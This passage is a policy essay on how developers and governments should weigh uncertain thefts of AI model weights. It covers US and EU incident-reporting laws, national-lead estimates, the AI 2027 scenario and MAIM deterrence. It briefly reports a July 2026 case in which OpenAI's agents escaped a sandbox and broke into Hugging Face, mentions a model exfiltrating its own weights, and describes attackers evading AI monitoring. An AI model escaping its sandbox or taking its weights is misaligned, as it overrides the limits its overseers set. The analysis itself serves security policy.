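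The figure of two to three days measures how much later dangerous AI arrives. To judge the delay as a security measure, one would need to know how much harder the next model will be to steal, and neither the figure nor Amodei's passage on the delay gives an estimate of that. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. If so, the delay did little to slow Anthropic's work, and any security work done in the meantime would still be worth having.

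Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland's group would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because it thinks that making AI safe will take many years and that the American lead is much shorter than that.

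A possible theft complicates both positions. If a state already has Anthropic's current weights, the lead is shorter than it looks, and a delay gives that state time to catch up. But if its intruders still have access, training the next model sooner lets them steal it sooner.

The threshold rule can roughly compare these losses in weeks of lead instead of dollars. The delay uses up six weeks, and the theft of a finished model could erase the whole lead of 26 to 52 weeks. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the extra security lowers the chance of theft by more than about 23 percentage points for a 26-week lead, or 12 for a 52-week lead. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work, but the comparison leaves out everything a thief could do with the model besides catching up.

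## How should governments treat a theft they cannot confirm?

A government usually has less evidence of a weight theft than the developer, which holds the logs and the original weights. Reporting laws could narrow that gap, but California's and New York's cover almost no weight thefts, even confirmed ones.

### What triggers a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable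 authority, such as the police. Legislators added the injury condition in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same definition, but its reporting period is shorter and starts earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Under the broader version that legislators passed in June 2025, a theft of weights could count as an incident before anyone was hurt if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to National Law Review's summary. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower final version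 on March 27, 2026.

Both state laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If a stolen model carried out a cyberattack on that scale without human oversight, the developer might have to report it even if nobody was injured. Under New York's law, a fall in the developer's own share price would not count towards the $1 billion.

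The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not treat every security breach as a serious incident. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary of draft EU guidance on high-risk systems, lists the harms as death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights.

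A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is much more specific about weights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and names the exfiltration of weights as an example. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or the model itself. The developer must report a breach if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt.

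That wording leaves two gaps. First, read strictly, it lets a developer act on suspicion that its model is linked to a breach, but it is unclear whether suspicion of the breach itself is enough. Second, the AI Act's definitions override the code's, so a developer could argue that a theft is not a serious incident if it has harmed nobody. A regulator might reply that losing exclusive control of a model is serious harm to property.

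| Rule | Is suspicion enough? | Must harm have followed? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Apparently not; the period starts when the developer discovers the incident | Yes: death, injury or a catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the facts support a reasonable belief | Yes, as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
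| EU AI Act | The duty to report does not say | Probably | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if the likelihood is reasonable | Not under the code's own wording | Five days after the developer becomes aware |

### One suspicious Monday

Suppose an engineer finds that an unknown account read every weight file three months ago. The network logs from that week no longer exist, and the company estimates a 60 per cent chance that somebody copied the model.

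In California, the company would not have to report the theft, even if it were certain of it, unless the theft led to a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The same is true in New York, where the "reasonable belief" test would require a report only if the company also had reason to think the stolen copy had hurt someone.

If the company has signed the EU code, it should report by Saturday. The first report would give approximate dates, the chain of events and the planned response. The company would then send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so it could close the case without learning whether anyone had copied the file.

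If the company had found no suspicious access and had only a general estimate of 15 per cent, none of these rules would clearly require a report. The code does not give a number for "reasonable likelihood", and without a particular breach the company would have little to put on the form.

Because of the injury condition, officials in California and New York will learn very little from the absence of reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 60 of the 200 victims knew about the theft. If investigators could trace an injury to one in 20 of the known thefts, three developers would have to report. An official who knew only that a developer had filed no report should lower the estimated probability that its weights were stolen from 20 per cent to about 19.8 per cent.

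A July 2026 case shows the same gap. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. KQED also notes that no law in force requires AI developers to tell the public about such incidents. Reports under SB 53 go to the state, which publishes only anonymised totals.

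The simplest fix would be to remove the injury condition. Officials would receive some reports of thefts that never happened, but a false report does little harm if it is confidential, and several reports together might reveal an intruder who had targeted more than one company.

A broader law would still depend on what the developer had chosen to find out. Under New York's wording, a company can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but it doesn't have to read old logs. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, far less than the $1.5 billion that the company in the earlier example lost by discovering a theft.

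### How a possible theft distorts the lead

Governments also have to estimate their lead over rivals in AI. Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that observers generally put Chinese AI about seven months behind American AI. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lead "might be far larger" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. The institute, which campaigns for tougher measures, does not estimate how much larger. The seven-month figure is based on models that outsiders can test, so if a Chinese ministry were secretly running stolen weights, the true gap would be smaller.

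Suppose the American government believes it is seven months ahead of China and is considering a five-month slowdown for safety work. It also thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that China has stolen the best American model. If a theft would wipe out the lead, the real lead is either seven months or nothing. The country therefore has an 85 per cent chance of still being ahead after the slowdown and a 15 per cent chance of being behind. Planning around the average lead of about six months (0.85 × 7) would miss that risk, because the average is longer than the slowdown.

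If a government assumed that a theft had happened, it would cancel the slowdown. In most cases it would give up five months of safety work because of a theft that never happened, and its rival might speed up in response. Even if the theft were real, the government would probably be overestimating its effect, since China would still be short of chips. A better plan would allow for both possibilities, for example by slowing down in stages while keeping the next model out of an intruder's reach.

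Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* criticises the common assumption that great powers will see clearly how fast their rivals' AI is advancing. Theft makes that progress harder to see, because a state that steals a model can skip the long training run that foreign intelligence might have spotted.

### A theft that everyone notices

The best-known description of a state stealing weights is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, China steals a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, an invented American company with security at RAND's level 3. Before the theft, China's leaders debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, because they expect OpenBrain to notice and improve its defences.

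In February 2027, the attackers use an insider's credentials to take about 100 gigabytes from each of roughly 25 servers. They keep each transfer below 1 gigabyte per second to avoid a conspicuous spike, and finish in under two hours. With an upload cap of 100 gigabytes a day for the whole data centre, the theft would have taken about a month.

An AI monitor notices an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". The government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the model. The attacks do little damage because DeepCent has cut its systems off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

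Each of these steps depends on the Americans knowing about the theft and who was behind it. That knowledge is less certain in the scenario's own technical notes, where the attackers either fool the live monitoring or disable it. If the monitor had missed the transfer, the president would have had no reason to retaliate, OpenBrain would have had no reason to tighten its security, and the White House would have gone on believing in a lead that had largely disappeared. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario, the theft of Agent-2 is again "not subtle". These are reasonable choices for a story, but readers may come away thinking that a government would know when to respond.

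### Theft in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider it implausible that a developer could keep a superpower out of its systems. They also think that publishing a powerful model would be worse than losing it to a rival superpower, since publication would give it to terrorists as well. They place weight theft on a ladder of increasingly hostile acts between states.

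The main proposal in "Superintelligence Strategy" is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert interference and go on to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. The threat is supposed to deter states from trying.

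The possibility of theft might even make such a system more stable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models, which implies that perfect security could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related problem that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one could do so only with missiles.

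That is a reason to be cautious about some kinds of security, but a weak reason to leave weights exposed, because many defences against copying do little to prevent sabotage. A limit on outgoing data, for example, doesn't protect a data centre's cooling system or power supply.

Critics of MAIM doubt that states could observe rivals' AI projects well enough to make it work. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. A state might attack because it mistook a rival's chip purchase, meant for ordinary cloud computing, for the start of a superintelligence project. Or it might miss a real breakthrough, and fear of missing one could push each side to strike first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also argues that states could not monitor the proposed red lines, and that sabotage might not stop a determined rival.

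Arnold also points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to copy its work. A developer that finds a foreign intruder near its weights may therefore not know whether the intruder came to watch, steal or prepare sabotage. If MAIM requires governments to tolerate some spying, they will also have to tolerate some intrusions that could have been thefts.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say inspections and agreed verification could reduce it, and that red lines can work without being precise. They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state even if nobody can tell who would carry it out.

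The first reply is fair, but it leaves the problem unsolved. The point about attribution applies to sabotage, since a state can fear an anonymous saboteur, but it is little help with theft, because a government has to know who the thief is to punish them. Inspections may also miss a stolen model unless it is part of a research programme large enough to need many chips.

### How sure does a government need to be?

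Governments can use the same kind of threshold as developers, but they also have to count the harm that a mistaken response would do to others. If G is the benefit of a response when the theft is real and H is the harm when it is not, the threshold is

H / (G + H).

Suppose an outside audit of a developer's security costs $5 million if there was no theft and brings a net benefit of $100 million if there was. The audit is worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 5/105, or about 5 per cent. A public accusation might do $1 billion of good if correct and $4 billion of harm if false, through trade retaliation and lost credibility. The government would then need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the accusation was correct. These figures are invented, and the true costs would be hard to estimate.

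An accusation can also be wrong either because there was no theft or because someone else committed it. If a government is 90 per cent sure that somebody stole the weights and, assuming a theft, 70 per cent sure which state did it, its accusation has a 63 per cent chance of being right (0.9 × 0.7). With the figures above, accusing that state would on average do about $850 million more harm than good. The audit does not require the government to know who the thief was.

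| Response | What the government needs to know | Cost if there was no theft |
|---|---|---|
| Setting security standards | That somebody could steal the next model | Slower research and higher costs |
| Ordering outside audits | The same | Auditors' fees and staff time |
| Sharing intelligence with a developer | That a threat is credible | A needless search, and possibly an exposed source |
| Questioning another government privately | That a particular state is a likely suspect | Some diplomatic friction |
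| Charging individuals | Enough to convince a jury about each person | Harm to innocent people |
| Accusing a state publicly, or imposing sanctions | That a theft happened and which state was responsible | Retaliation and less trust in later accusations |
| Sabotaging the suspected thief | The same, with very little doubt | Possible military escalation |

### Steps that need little proof

Security standards are the easiest response to justify. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but neither sets a minimum level of protection. A standard also has to specify the kind of attacker it should stop. The EU code defines a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, far less than a state could spend.

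Outside auditors could search for thefts that a company would prefer not to find. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The commitment is voluntary, and it will help detect theft only if the auditors can examine the systems that hold weights and test whether staff notice staged intrusions. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Evaluators with access to security logs could check a company's claim that it had no indications of theft.

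Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to share threat intelligence with developers. An agency can pass on an intruder's methods or a list of suspicious internet addresses without first confirming a theft. It may still hold back to protect a source, as the FBI did with Jack Childs. Sending the same technical warning to every large developer would reveal less than calling only the suspected victim.

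### The cost of a false accusation

A false accusation would give an innocent state a reason to retaliate, and the victim might stop looking for the real thief. It would also make a later, correct accusation easier to dismiss. An accusation can cause harm at home too, as it did when investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee. If the government has only one secret source, it may have to choose between exposing that source and asking the public to take its word.

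The accusations of 2026 show how easily distillation can be mistaken for weight theft. The White House memo of April 23 concerned distillation, for which developers had account records. But the Washington Examiner reported that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models, which many readers would take to mean that hackers had copied the weights. Officials who suspect a weight theft would need to say plainly that they mean copied weights, not distillation, and how sure they are. The joint advisory of September also concerned distillation, so it offers no precedent for accusing a state of copying weights.

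A government can sometimes punish an intrusion without proving a theft. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state's break-in at a company's production systems would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. He expected officials to name the hacking group and eventually bring charges or impose sanctions. If investigators can prove that someone broke in but not that they copied anything, prosecutors can charge the break-in alone. That charge would be accurate whether or not the intruder took the weights, though it might be too mild if they did.

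### China may fear theft as well

Chinese officials have discussed prosecuting people who steal or leak the country's AI technology under its national security law. The officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Zafar (2026) in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*. The report does not say that anyone has stolen Chinese weights.

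Foreign spies have little reason to steal Chinese models while Chinese companies publish the weights. If Beijing makes its best models secret, spies will have more reason to steal them, and Chinese developers will face the same doubts as American ones about whether their weights have been stolen. A thief anywhere would also gain more from stealing an American model, because the free alternatives would be further behind.

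Washington and Beijing might then both have an interest in a private channel for asking about a suspected intrusion. Neither could rely on a simple denial, but a private question is easier to withdraw than a public accusation, and the other side might produce evidence that a criminal group or a third country was responsible.
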